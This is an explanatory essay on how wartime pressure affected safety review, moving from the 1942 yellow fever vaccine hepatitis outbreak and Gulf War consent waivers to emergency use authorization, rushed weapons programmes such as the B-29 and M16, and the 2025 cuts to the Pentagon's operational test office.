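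Wartime drug review was much weaker than today's. A manufacturer did not have to show that its drug worked, and an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act within a set time, normally 60 days (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). Experts could test unapproved drugs on patients, and the law did not require them to ask for consent. Vaccines came under a separate 1902 law, which the National Institute of Health enforced by licensing manufacturers. That law covered vaccines that were sold, bartered or exchanged, so it may not have applied to one that a charity gave away.

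Congress did not suspend the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's safety review of new drugs during the war. Manufacturers filed more than 6,000 new drug applications in the act's first nine years, according to the FDA's *Part III*. The worst medical accident in the American forces during the war came from a vaccine that reached soldiers without such an application.

### Human serum in the yellow fever vaccine

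Yellow fever is a viral disease that mosquitoes spread in parts of Africa and South America. In 1940 the Army asked the Rockefeller Foundation, whose New York laboratories had developed a vaccine, to make enough for troops going to the tropics. The foundation supplied it for free.

The vaccine contained a live, weakened virus that died quickly in water or salt solution. The makers kept it alive by mixing it with human serum, the liquid that remains after blood clots. They preferred human serum because animal serum caused more reactions.

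Doctors had already seen vaccines of this kind cause jaundice, a yellowing of the skin due to liver disease. In England, 89 of about 3,100 people developed it in the months after their injections. In 1939 and 1940, three batches led to outbreaks in Brazil, where researchers studied 1,072 cases and counted at least 32 deaths. The English researchers suspected a second virus from a serum donor. They thought it had contaminated their stock of yellow fever virus, so they replaced the stock but kept using serum. Brazil replaced its stock and stopped using serum.

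The foundation's scientists knew about these outbreaks, according to the official investigation, *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States* (Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, 1944). They chose a virus strain from Colombia, where more than 600,000 people had received a vaccine containing serum without any reported jaundice. But the Colombian laboratory had also watched its serum donors, volunteers in a Bogotá prison, for jaundice for a month or more after taking their blood. The New York laboratory was almost always short of serum and usually used up each week's supply by the end of the following week, which left no time to watch donors this way.

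A vaccine without serum was available in principle. Wilbur Sawyer, who directed the foundation's health division, and his colleague Johannes Bauer knew of the Brazilian version but kept the serum because nobody had fully tested the alternative in the field. Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins (2013), in *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s*, report this decision and argue that the outbreak that followed was avoidable. They cite published warnings dating back to 1885, when 191 of 1,289 workers at a Bremen shipyard developed jaundice after a smallpox vaccination that used human lymph. None of the 500 men who received lymph from another source fell ill.

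The evidence that human serum in yellow fever vaccine could cause jaundice looked less clear in 1941 than it does now. London hospitals had given serum from recovered measles patients to 36,000 people, and doctors who followed most of them for at least three months found no jaundice. Brazil's serum-free vaccine had also caused inflammation of the brain in some recipients. Researchers later blamed the virus strain, but at the time it seemed that removing the serum might have created a new danger. Soviet doctors had reported in 1940 that 92 of 350 people developed jaundice after injections containing human serum. That issue of the journal never reached New York's medical libraries, apparently because of the war, and American yellow fever researchers did not see the report until summer 1942.

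The foundation tested each batch for bacteria and for its effect on animals, but neither test could detect the contaminant. It also asked military doctors to report reactions and to send blood taken a month after vaccination from one in every hundred people, to check that they had become immune. Jaundice took between 60 and 150 days to appear, so the blood samples came too early to show it.

By April 1942 the foundation had distributed more than seven million doses. Reports of jaundice in Army camps reached the makers in March, and on 20 March the Army's surgeon general sent Sawyer and others to California to investigate. On 13 April they advised the surgeon general to suspend the more recent batches, and two days later he stopped the use of all the foundation's vaccine.

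Nine of the 117 batches that the Army received accounted for 88% of the cases that doctors traced to a batch. The three worst, which the laboratory made between 5 and 9 February, about a month before the alarm, caused more than half of the traced cases. If the Army had first given each batch to a small group and waited five months, it would probably have caught them, but it would have had almost no vaccine to send with troops leaving that winter.

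Army hospitals admitted 49,233 soldiers with hepatitis, or liver inflammation, in 1942, and the vaccine had caused nearly all of the cases. Thomas and colleagues put the deaths at 84 and the average hospital stay at 49 days. The true number of infections was much larger. Seeff and colleagues tested the blood of 597 veterans in 1985 and published the results in 1987 as *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis*. They found antibodies to hepatitis B in 97% of veterans who had received suspect vaccine and developed jaundice, 76% of those who had received it and stayed well, and 13% of those who had received the later, serum-free vaccine. They estimated that about 330,000 people may have caught the virus. Very few became long-term carriers.

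Nobody had waived a rule. The foundation made the vaccine, judged whether it was safe, and supplied leading members of the team that investigated it. The team nonetheless published its findings batch by batch and blamed the serum. The Army told its officers the cause during the epidemic, in Tactical and Technical Trends' *Jaundice Among U.S. Troops* (1942), but the U.S. Army Medical Department did not publish its annual report for that fiscal year, presumably because it contained classified information.

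The makers' choice of vaccine is easier to defend than the Army's choice of whom to vaccinate. Commanders did not know where they might send soldiers, or whether Japan would invade areas at risk of yellow fever, so they ordered the injection for everyone. After the outbreak the Army limited it to people travelling to or through places where yellow fever was present. Doing so a year earlier would have spared most of the patients, whatever the vaccine contained. The foundation also changed its manufacturing quickly, supplying over four million doses without serum in the rest of 1942, and doctors reported no further jaundice from the vaccine.

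### How penicillin got a stricter review

The war led to more testing of penicillin. British scientists had shown that the drug could cure infections but could not make enough of it, so in 1942 they turned to American industry. More than twenty companies joined the government's programme, and production met military needs by 1944, according to the National Library of Medicine.

Because penicillin was scarce, the government could control research on it. A committee under Chester Keefer, a Boston physician, decided which civilian patients could have the drug, and doctors who wanted it had to report their results in a standard way. Keefer's group published its findings on 500 patients in 1943. Army hospitals ran their own studies of infected wounds. After John Mahoney, a Public Health Service doctor, appeared to cure four men of syphilis in 1943, a network of clinics tested several doses on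 more patients and reported on 1,418 of them in 1944. Few of these studies had an untreated comparison group, so they would not satisfy the FDA today. But they covered far more patients than any single hospital could have treated, and quickly showed which infections responded and at what dose.

Penicillin also varied from batch to batch, because manufacturers grew it from mould and purified it with differing success. The FDA tested batches for the armed forces during the war. On 6 July 1945, as companies began to sell the drug widely to civilians, Congress made the testing compulsory. Its amendment required the government to certify every batch against standards strong enough to "adequately insure safety and efficacy of use" (U.S. Congress, 1945). Manufacturers could not sell penicillin across state lines without that certificate or a temporary release.

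The word "efficacy" mattered because Congress did not require proof that drugs in general worked until 1962. Maliha (2018), in *Obsolete to Useful to Obsolete Once Again*, describes the penicillin rule as one of the FDA's first attempts to regulate effectiveness and thinks it helped people accept broader regulation later. Congress extended batch testing to other antibiotics and did not repeal the section until 1997, long after better manufacturing had made it outdated.

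The war was only one cause of the penicillin law. The U.S. Congress had used nearly identical words for insulin in December 1941, when the University of Toronto's patent was about to expire, ending the university's power to control quality. Lawmakers would have had that model for penicillin even in peacetime. Because of the war, the new drug reached millions of people quickly, and the government was already buying and testing it. The Army could also lose soldiers to a weak batch of penicillin within days, whereas contaminated vaccine did its damage months later.

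Other wartime medical work also improved safety. Hoyt (2006) credits collaborations between the military, universities and companies with producing the first licensed influenza vaccine, a typhus vaccine to replace one that had lost its potency, and safer vaccines against smallpox and tetanus.

### Unapproved drugs in the Gulf War

The 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness also ended automatic approval. It made researchers get consent from people who received experimental drugs, unless the researchers judged this "not feasible" or against the patient's interests. Legislators seem to have been thinking of cases such as unconscious patients. In 1990 the Pentagon asked the FDA to apply the exception to troops.

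Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and American commanders feared that it would use chemical and biological weapons against the troops they were sending to the region. They wanted to protect the troops with two products that the FDA had not approved for that use.

The first product was pyridostigmine bromide, a pill that doctors had prescribed since the 1950s for a muscle disease, usually in larger doses. Nerve agents kill by disabling an enzyme that lets muscles relax. Soman, one of these agents, does this permanently within minutes, before the standard antidotes can work. Pyridostigmine ties up part of the body's enzyme for a few hours and then releases it. A soldier who takes the pill beforehand therefore has some working enzyme left after the soman has gone, provided he also gets the antidotes. Researchers could not expose people to soman, so the evidence came from animals. The second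 product was a vaccine against botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis. Laboratory workers had received it for years under the rules for experimental drugs.

The Pentagon argued that it could not require each soldier's consent in combat, since a soldier who refused protection might endanger the rest of the unit. The FDA agreed, and on 21 December 1990 it issued a rule that took effect immediately, without the usual public comment period. The rule allowed the FDA commissioner to declare consent "not feasible" for a particular product in a particular military operation if the Pentagon asked, an ethics board approved, and no satisfactory alternative existed. Each waiver lasted up to a year. By early January the commissioner had granted waivers for both products.

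An anonymous soldier and his wife sued Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, that month. They argued in *Doe v. Sullivan* that Congress had never meant the 1962 exception to cover healthy, conscious adults. The trial judge dismissed the case on 31 January 1991, two weeks after the bombing began, partly because he did not think courts should second-guess a military decision. The appeals court ruled in July, after the war had ended, that the words "not feasible" were broad enough to cover combat. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion.

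The Pentagon estimated that about 250,000 American troops took pyridostigmine. About 8,000 received the botulinum vaccine, which commanders in the region had made voluntary. The FDA had granted the waivers on the understanding that the Pentagon would give troops written information, keep records and collect reports of side effects. In 1997 it told the Pentagon that much of this had not happened. Many soldiers never saw the information sheet on pyridostigmine, and medical files generally did not show who had taken it or how much.

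The Pentagon's failure to record who took pyridostigmine pills still affects medical research. At least a quarter of the nearly 700,000 American veterans of the Gulf War developed a lasting combination of fatigue, pain, and memory problems. A federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that pyridostigmine and pesticides were among the causes, while panels of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, had found the evidence insufficient. Since researchers mostly cannot look up who took the pills, they have to ask veterans. Sick veterans may remember more pills than healthy ones who took the same number, which would make the drug look more harmful than it was. The missing records therefore make it harder to show either that the drug caused harm or that it was safe.

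The FDA's 1990 rule stayed in force for eight years after the war. In October 1998 Congress allowed only the president to waive a service member's consent to an experimental drug, and only in writing. President Clinton issued an order on the procedure in September 1999, and the FDA replaced its rule days later. The new rule required the ethics board reviewing a waiver request to include at least three members from outside the federal government. In 2004 Congress limited the grounds for a waiver to national security. No president is known to have signed such a waiver.

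Meanwhile the Pentagon obtained ordinary approval for pyridostigmine, which had seemed impossible in the four months before the Gulf War. In 2002 the FDA began to accept animal evidence of effectiveness where human trials would be unethical. On that basis it approved the drug against soman in February 2003, twelve years after the Gulf War and weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

### The anthrax vaccine in court

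In 1998 the Pentagon began requiring all service members to be vaccinated against anthrax, a bacterial disease that is most dangerous when people inhale its spores. The government had licensed the vaccine in 1970, so commanders did not think they needed consent. Several hundred service members refused, and the services punished many of them and court-martialled some.

The legal question was whether the vaccine's 1970 licence covered inhaled anthrax. The main human trial, in the 1950s, studied mill workers who handled goat hair. It showed good protection against anthrax overall, but most of the cases were skin infections. Only five workers caught the inhaled form, too few to show whether the vaccine prevented it, and none of the five had completed the vaccine course. An expert panel had pointed out this lack of evidence in a review that the FDA published in 1985 and then left unfinished.

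Six people challenged the Pentagon's compulsory anthrax vaccination in *Doe v. Rumsfeld*. On 22 December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that the vaccine was experimental when used against inhaled anthrax, so the Pentagon needed either service members' consent or a written waiver from the president. He wrote that the government could not make service members "serve as guinea pigs for experimental drugs". Eight days later the FDA completed its eighteen-year-old review and declared the vaccine effective against every form of the disease. The judge then lifted his order for everyone except the plaintiffs. In October 2004 he stopped compulsory vaccination altogether, because the FDA had not given the public a proper chance to comment on its decision.

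The plaintiffs won on procedure, and nobody had shown that the vaccine was ineffective or unusually harmful. The Institute of Medicine had judged it acceptably safe and effective in 2002, including against inhaled anthrax. But unlike *Doe v. Sullivan*, the case did enforce the requirement for consent. Under the 1998 law, only the President could waive it, and he had not done so.

### Emergency use authorization

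By the time of the October ruling, the Pentagon had another option, emergency use authorization. Congress had created it for military emergencies in a defence act of November 2003, then extended it to civilian ones in the Project BioShield Act of July 2004, as part of the response to the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001. The power is in section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress had originally passed after the sulfanilamide deaths.

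Authorization under Section 564 has two stages. First, a cabinet department finds that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one, and the health secretary declares that the circumstances justify authorizations. Then the FDA decides whether to authorize each product. The FDA issued its first authorization on 27 January 2005, for the anthrax vaccine. The table shows how the law's tests apply to that authorization.

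| What the law asks | The anthrax vaccine in January 2005 |
|---|---|
| Is there an emergency, or a significant potential for one? | The Pentagon found a significant potential for a military emergency involving anthrax in December 2004, and the health secretary made his declaration on 14 January |
| Can the threat cause a serious or life-threatening disease? | Yes. Inhaled anthrax kills most people who go untreated |
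| Is it reasonable to believe, on all the evidence, that the product "may be effective"? | The mill trial and experiments in which vaccinated monkeys survived inhaled spores |
| Do the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks? | Mostly sore arms and short illnesses, with rare severe reactions, against a disease that is usually fatal |
| Is there no adequate, approved and available alternative? | Approved antibiotics work after exposure, but troops might not know in time that they had inhaled spores |

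The vaccine met the medical criteria fairly easily. The weakest part of the case was the claim that there was an emergency. American inspectors had reported three months earlier that Iraq no longer had stockpiles of biological weapons. But the Pentagon, which wanted the vaccine, also judged the threat, and it had to show only that an attack was a significant possibility, not that it was likely.

"May be effective" is a much lower standard than the "substantial evidence" that ordinary approval requires, but the law attaches conditions. The FDA must, as far as practicable, make sure recipients know that the product has only emergency authorization, what its benefits and risks are, how much remains unknown, and that they may refuse it. It must also provide for monitoring and reporting of side effects, and it can require records. It periodically reviews each authorization and can revoke it.

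The FDA required the Pentagon to tell troops in a leaflet that they would not be punished for refusing the anthrax vaccine. Judge Sullivan amended his order in April 2005 to let vaccination resume on those terms. Officials later said that roughly half of the troops offered the vaccine declined it. The FDA meanwhile held the public consultation it had skipped, and in December 2005 again found the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax. The authorization lapsed the next month, and the Pentagon announced in October 2006 that vaccination would again be compulsory for troops going to high-risk areas.

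### Is a permanent exception better than an improvised one?

In fourteen years the United States went from a rule that one agency wrote in a hurry to a standing law with criteria, conditions and a named decision-maker. The later arrangement was clearly better on consent. Soldiers in 2005 were given a leaflet and a choice, whereas in 1990 they had to take an unapproved drug, often without any explanation, and the Pentagon could not say afterwards who had taken it.

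A legal route for emergency use also makes it harder for the military to demand its own authority over unapproved products. In 2017 some members of Congress wanted to let the Pentagon authorize such products for its forces without the FDA. Military doctors were frustrated by the lack of freeze-dried plasma, which medics can carry to wounded soldiers far from a hospital. The FDA objected, and Congress instead told it to give military requests priority and widened section 564, the emergency use provision, to cover more battlefield threats. The agency authorized a French freeze-dried plasma the following July. Soldiers got the plasma and the decision stayed with an independent evaluator, which would have been difficult if the law had offered no option short of full approval.

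Critics worry that an exception becomes routine once it is easy to use, and the law's history gives them some support. An emergency declaration originally expired after a year unless the health secretary renewed it, but Congress removed that limit in 2013, so a declaration now lasts until an official ends it. The FDA has issued hundreds of authorizations since 2005, most for COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines.

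The law also commits these decisions to the government's discretion, which makes it hard for outsiders to bring a challenge like the one that stopped the anthrax programme. An act of December 2005 shields manufacturers from most lawsuits over emergency products. The president can still take away a service member's right to refuse by finding in writing that it conflicts with national security, so compulsion like that of 1990 remains possible.

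An authorization can also remove the pressure to find out whether a product works. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the FDA authorized peramivir, an intravenous antiviral drug, for severely ill hospital patients. Doctors gave it to more than a thousand people, but outside a controlled trial, so nobody could tell how many would have recovered without it. The FDA did not approve the drug until 2014, for uncomplicated influenza. Penicillin had been scarce too, but Keefer's committee had made doctors supply data in return for it. Section 564 lets the FDA require record-keeping but does not make anyone run a trial.

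## What happened when aircraft and weapons were built before testing was finished?

Weapons buyers use concurrency, which means starting mass production of a system while engineers are still testing it. Similarly, an emergency authorization lets doctors use a medicine before its maker has finished proving that it works.

### Why build first and test later?

A cautious buyer would test a few prototypes and correct the design before paying for a factory, but that takes a long time. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, aircraft rarely went from conception to combat in less than three years and often took five or more, even though the service worked hard during the war to shorten that time. Every type of aircraft the Army's air arm flew in the war was already in production or development before Pearl Harbor.

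Concurrency saves time by overlapping these steps. The buyer pays for it when a test reveals a fault in weapons that have already left the factory:

*repair bill = number built before testers find the fault × cost of repairing each one*

Suppose a factory makes 50 aircraft a month and testers find a fault after a year. The air force then has 600 faulty aircraft. If each repair costs 5% of the purchase price, repairing them all costs as much as 30 new aircraft. A government at war might pay that to have the aircraft a year sooner. But if the fault is in the wing, each repair might cost nearly as much as a new aircraft.

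The formula does not account for the people who fly the aircraft before anyone finds the fault, or for the effect on the testers. A buyer who already owns 600 aircraft will be very reluctant to stop, whatever the testers find, so concurrency weakens a review even when every planned test takes place.

### The B-29

The B-29, a long-range American bomber, cost about $3 billion to develop and produce, more than the atomic bomb. According to King Air Magazine's *Wichita Builds the B-29*, the Army approved Boeing's design in September 1940, ordered 250 planes a year later, and doubled the order six months after that. The first prototype did not fly until 21 September 1942, when Boeing's chief test pilot, Eddie Allen, took it up.

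Its engine, the Wright R-3350, was also new. Its 18 cylinders were packed so tightly that it overheated. Its crankcase contained magnesium, which burns fiercely. On 30 December, an engine caught fire on the second prototype's first flight, but Allen managed to land. Engine trouble then kept the aircraft on the ground for much of the winter. This Day in Aviation records that its first eight flights totaled 7 hours and 27 minutes. On the ninth, on 18 February 1943, another engine fire spread to the wing, and the bomber crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle. The crash killed all eleven people on board, including Allen, as well as about twenty workers and a firefighter.

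The Army kept production going and, with President Roosevelt's approval, put a single office in charge of building, testing and modifying the bomber and training its crews. Boeing did not finish the initial testing of the first prototype until 28 October 1943. In *The XB-29*, the Boeing test pilot Bob Robbins recalls that it made 24 flights in five and a half weeks without an engine failure. By then the factory in Wichita, Kansas, was already building bombers for combat.

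The following month, in Cairo, Roosevelt promised the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek that B-29s based in China would bomb Japan by spring. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29's Battle of Kansas* explains that Roosevelt feared China might drop out of the war. By mid-January 1944 Wichita had built 97 of the bombers, but only 16 could fly. Engineers changed the design so often that new aircraft went straight from the assembly line to depots for rebuilding.

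General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, visited Kansas in January and again in March. On the second visit he found the programme in chaos and called it "a disgrace to the Army Air Forces" in a memo quoted in Kirtland Air Force Base's *A Case Study in Modernization*. Over the next five weeks, mechanics and hundreds of Boeing workers repaired and modified the aircraft at four Kansas airfields, often outdoors in the snow. The Army had about 150 bombers ready by mid-April.

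The first B-29 reached India on 2 April. On 5 June, 98 of them set out to bomb Bangkok, and the Army lost five, none to enemy fire. Ten days later, about fifty struck a steelworks at Yawata in Japan. According to the Kansas Historical Society's *The Battle of Kansas*, workers in Wichita had built every bomber in that raid under rush orders, before engineers could fix all the faults.

The Army ordered the B-29 before testing was finished, and the first production bombers arrived two years after the first order. If the Army had waited for the test results of October 1943, the same two years would have ended in autumn 1945, after Japan's surrender. Building the factories early might have saved some time, but the B-29 would probably still have missed most or all of the war. Instead, B-29s bombed Japan heavily from the Mariana Islands from November 1944, burned much of Tokyo in March 1945, and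 dropped both atomic bombs. The raids killed several hundred thousand people, and historians still argue over how much they shortened the war.

The rush in Kansas to meet Roosevelt's spring deadline is harder to defend than ordering the bomber early, which made it available for the last year of the war. The rush mainly kept a promise to an ally, and the government's Strategic Bombing Survey concluded after the war that the raids on Japan from China had been too light and inaccurate to achieve much.

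### Accidents at home

The Army Air Forces had more than 52,000 aircraft accidents in the continental United States between December 1941 and August 1945, according to its own statistics. The accidents killed nearly 15,000 people, about eleven a day, and wrecked almost 14,000 aircraft.

Building aircraft before testing was finished caused only some of these deaths. The Army was training huge numbers of inexperienced pilots, many of whom would have crashed even in thoroughly tested aircraft. The accident rate per hour flown fell later in the war as training and maintenance improved. But novices were the least able to cope with design faults, and the Army was teaching them on new types of aircraft.

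### A Senate committee looks for faults

The Army ordered the Martin B-26, a twin-engined bomber, from drawings in 1939 without asking for a prototype. Its short wings made it fast, but they also meant pilots had to land it at high speed, and novices often lost control if an engine failed during take-off. Between August 1942 and October 1943, thirteen B-26s came down in Tampa Bay, near a training base in Florida.

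Harry Truman's Senate committee on war contracts took up the complaints, while the Army ran its own inquiry. Truman later recalled asking the manufacturer, Glenn Martin, why he had not widened the B-26's wings. Martin replied that the plans were too far along and that he already had the contract, and he gave way only when Truman threatened to cut off the money. Martin lengthened the wings by six feet and enlarged the tail, but the bomber had also become heavier, so it still landed fast. Better training probably helped at least as much as the design changes. B-26 units in Europe went on to have one of the lowest loss rates of any American bomber, so canceling it, as some people had wanted, would have meant losing a useful aircraft.

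In 1943 the committee investigated a Wright Aeronautical factory in Lockland, Ohio. The company had designed the B-29's engine, but this factory made engines for other military aircraft. Witnesses testified that the company had passed defective engines and parts, and that Army officers had overruled inspectors who objected. The Army at first denied the charges, but it then held its own investigation, and courts-martial convicted three officers of neglect of duty. Army officials complained that engine output fell sharply afterwards because inspectors had become too cautious. Nobody established how many crashes, if any, the engines had caused.

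The committee's success shows that a legislature can add scrutiny during a war. The Senate created it in March 1941 with a budget of $15,000 and gave it more money after the United States entered the war. It could subpoena witnesses and documents, its members visited factories, and workers wrote to it about what they had seen. It held some hearings in private to protect military information. It also let government departments comment on draft reports, which caught mistakes and made the final versions harder to dismiss.

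Truman accepted limits in return. He had read about a congressional committee that interfered with generals during the American Civil War, so he kept his own committee out of strategy and tactics. Secret weapons work was also off limits, and he had already backed away from investigating Hanford. The senators could therefore expose a bad aircraft engine but not a hazard inside the atomic bomb project. They had the best access to programs whose faults thousands of workers and pilots could already see.

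### The M16 rifle

The M16 failed in Vietnam mainly because the Army changed it after testing. Eugene Stoner's original design worked well with one type of gunpowder. In 1964 the Army switched to another, which left more residue and made the rifle fire faster than it was designed to. The Army had also decided against lining the chamber with chrome, so the chamber corroded in the humid climate. Spent cartridges stuck inside, and soldiers sometimes had to push them out with a rod during a firefight. Many soldiers had no cleaning kit, and some had heard that the rifle hardly needed cleaning.

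The manufacturer, Colt, had warned that rifles using the new powder might exceed the Army's limit on firing speed. The Army let Colt use the old powder for its acceptance tests, then sent the rifles to Vietnam with ammunition containing the new powder. The tests therefore did not cover the combination of rifle and powder that soldiers used.

Soldiers and their families wrote to Congress, and in 1967 a House subcommittee under Richard Ichord investigated. It concluded that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition problem bordered on criminal negligence. Nobody knows how many soldiers died because their rifles jammed. The Army added the chrome lining, modified the mechanism, and handed out cleaning kits. The rifle became reliable, and American forces have used versions of it ever since.

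### A wartime modification that outlived its war

When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain needed to patrol the ocean some 8,000 miles from home. Its Nimrod patrol aircraft could not refuel in flight, so engineers added refuelling equipment within weeks, using parts from old bombers. The aircraft flew long missions over the South Atlantic, and the war ended in June. The Royal Air Force kept the improvised equipment until 1989, when engineers replaced it with a permanent version.

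On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight, and it exploded before the crew could land. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate. He concluded in October 2009 that fuel had probably overflowed from a tank during refuelling and run back into a compartment in the aircraft's body. A pipe carrying very hot air from the engines ran through that compartment, and gaps in the pipe's insulation let the fuel touch it and ignite.

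The danger had built up in stages, mostly in peacetime. Some of the hot-air pipework was part of the original 1969 aircraft, and the rest was added about ten years later. The refuelling equipment then created a new way for fuel to reach the pipework. Engineers working in haste in 1982 could reasonably have overlooked the combination, but those who made the equipment permanent in 1989 were not under wartime pressure.

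Haddon-Cave was harshest about a later review, the safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared for the defence ministry between 2001 and 2005. A safety case sets out every serious hazard and explains why the aircraft is acceptably safe. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The ministry's team wrongly treated a fire in the compartment where the fatal fire later started as improbable, and the company hired to give independent advice went along with the process. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for thirty years. Haddon-Cave also thought that heavy pressure to cut costs had distracted the ministry's leaders from safety.

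The war therefore explains why Britain fitted the equipment so quickly, but not why the hazard lasted another 24 years. Nobody properly checked the shortcut after the emergency, and when the ministry finally paid for a full review, the reviewers assumed the conclusion in advance. Britain set up an independent regulator for military aviation in 2010, as Haddon-Cave had recommended.

### Armoured vehicles for Iraq

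Delay sometimes kills more people than haste. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, insurgents buried bombs beside and under roads, and the Humvee's flat underside took the full force of the blast. Mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) sit higher and have a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast outwards. South African forces had used similar designs for decades. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 MRAPs, but Marine Corps headquarters did not act on the request and relied on adding armour to Humvees instead.

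Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the Pentagon's top priority in May 2007. The Pentagon bought test vehicles from several companies, blew them up at a proving ground in Maryland, and rejected designs that protected the occupants poorly. It ordered thousands before testers had finished checking reliability and handling, and more than 10,000 had reached Iraq by the end of 2008.

Production of the MRAPs overlapped with testing, but the buyers tested blast protection, the most important quality, early. The vehicles rolled over easily and were too heavy for many roads in Afghanistan, so the Pentagon bought a lighter version for use there in 2009. Military figures suggested that bomb attacks killed or wounded about 6% of the people in MRAPs, compared with 22% in Humvees. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later disputed the size of the benefit, finding that MRAPs saved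 few more lives than Humvees with added armour, at a much higher price. Commanders also used the two vehicles on different routes, which makes the raw percentages hard to compare. But MRAPs clearly protected people against bombs under the hull better than standard Humvees did. Arguments about money and priorities caused most of the two-year delay, so cutting safety tests in 2005 would have saved almost no time.

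### The operational test office

In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to check independently whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Legislators were reacting to the M16 and to the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that had embarrassed the Army in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for it, according to a letter published by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). After the Army ran unrealistic trials of the Bradley armoured vehicle, Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at vehicles to see whether the crew would survive.

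The director approves test plans for major weapons and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. The director's office covers programmes above a legal threshold of $525 million in development costs or $3 billion in purchases, in 2020 dollars (Albon 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*). By law, a major weapon must normally complete operational tests before it moves from limited to full production, although the director cannot veto a purchase.

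That restriction has been loose even in peacetime. The Pentagon began buying F-35 fighters in 2007 but did not approve full production until March 2024, when it and its allies already had nearly a thousand. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting chief buyer, said in 2012 that starting production years before the first test flight had been "acquisition malpractice". The United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan during the early purchases, but neither war required a stealth fighter.

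On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the office to drop all "non-statutory" functions and keep only 30 civilian and 15 military posts (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He ended its contractor support within a week and said that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The law that created the office did not change, but Hegseth in effect suspended it by cutting the staff who carried it out.

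Accounts of the cut disagree about its size because they count different groups. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defense official's total of 94 staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted civilian positions in findings published on 30 June 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's figure of 126 authorized positions, 106 of them filled. A breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 for the same month.

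| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 126 | Civilian positions the office could fill before the order |
| 106 | Those positions that had someone in them |
| 94 | Staff according to the official: 82 civilians and 12 military |
| 89 | Sum of the civilian positions in GAO's breakdown for May 2025 |
| 46 | Press total for the new limit: 30 civilians, 15 military and one senior executive |
| 45 | The same limit if the senior executive is one of the 30 civilians, as the order's wording suggests |
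| 30 | Civilian positions in June 2025 |
| 45 | Civilian positions in January 2026, after a partial recovery |

The 37 positions missing from GAO's breakdown may have belonged to directorates that the office abolished. The official's count of 82 civilians may leave out people on loan from the armed services, whom Hegseth sent back. The cut was 76% of authorized civilian positions, close to the 74% in Warren's letter, but about half of the official's total, which includes military staff. The two figures of 45 are not comparable because only one includes military staff.

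The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years at 237 or more. GAO found several reasons, including finished tests, cancelled or merged programmes, and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole fall. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog that opposes the cuts, looked only at operational testing. Its *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports a drop from 251 to 152 programmes between May and July 2025. POGO notes that the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the XM7, the Army's first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family.

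The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in unfamiliar fields such as electronic warfare. They lost access to a contractor's database of test results for about two months. They also worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier", to avoid tests that the law requires of major programmes. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts (Military Times, 2026).

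GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. After one year, this is only mildly reassuring, because faults in combat equipment can take much longer to appear and the staff who would normally document them lost their jobs.

Hegseth has defended taking more risk with new weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, meaning that late equipment puts troops in more danger. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also put speed first. The Iraq vehicles support part of his argument, but their buyers kept the blast tests and cut delays elsewhere. Shrinking the test office does not speed up production or budget decisions.

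Hegseth ordered the cuts nine months before the war with Iran began, and the office had partly recovered, to 45 civilian posts, by September 2025. Unnamed sources told Albon that senior officials were frustrated by the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system that the administration then priced at $175 billion. They also described long-standing friction with the armed services. The sources may have had their own grievances, but their account fits the timing of the cuts better than the war does. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published days into the war, its acting director, Carroll Quade, wrote that the office had kept its independence and would support Hegseth's plans for faster weapons purchases.

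The office did change one practice during the war. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The risk is real because software can now easily combine thousands of scattered details. But the law requires an unclassified annual report to be published online, and any serious adversary could have copied the old reports years ago, so the restriction would mainly protect information in future ones. POGO found in August that many of the files were still at their old web addresses, and it published copies. The war may have made officials more willing to hide the reports, but POGO had already complained in 2018 and 2022 about shrinking public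 access.

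## Why would a government at war accept more risk?

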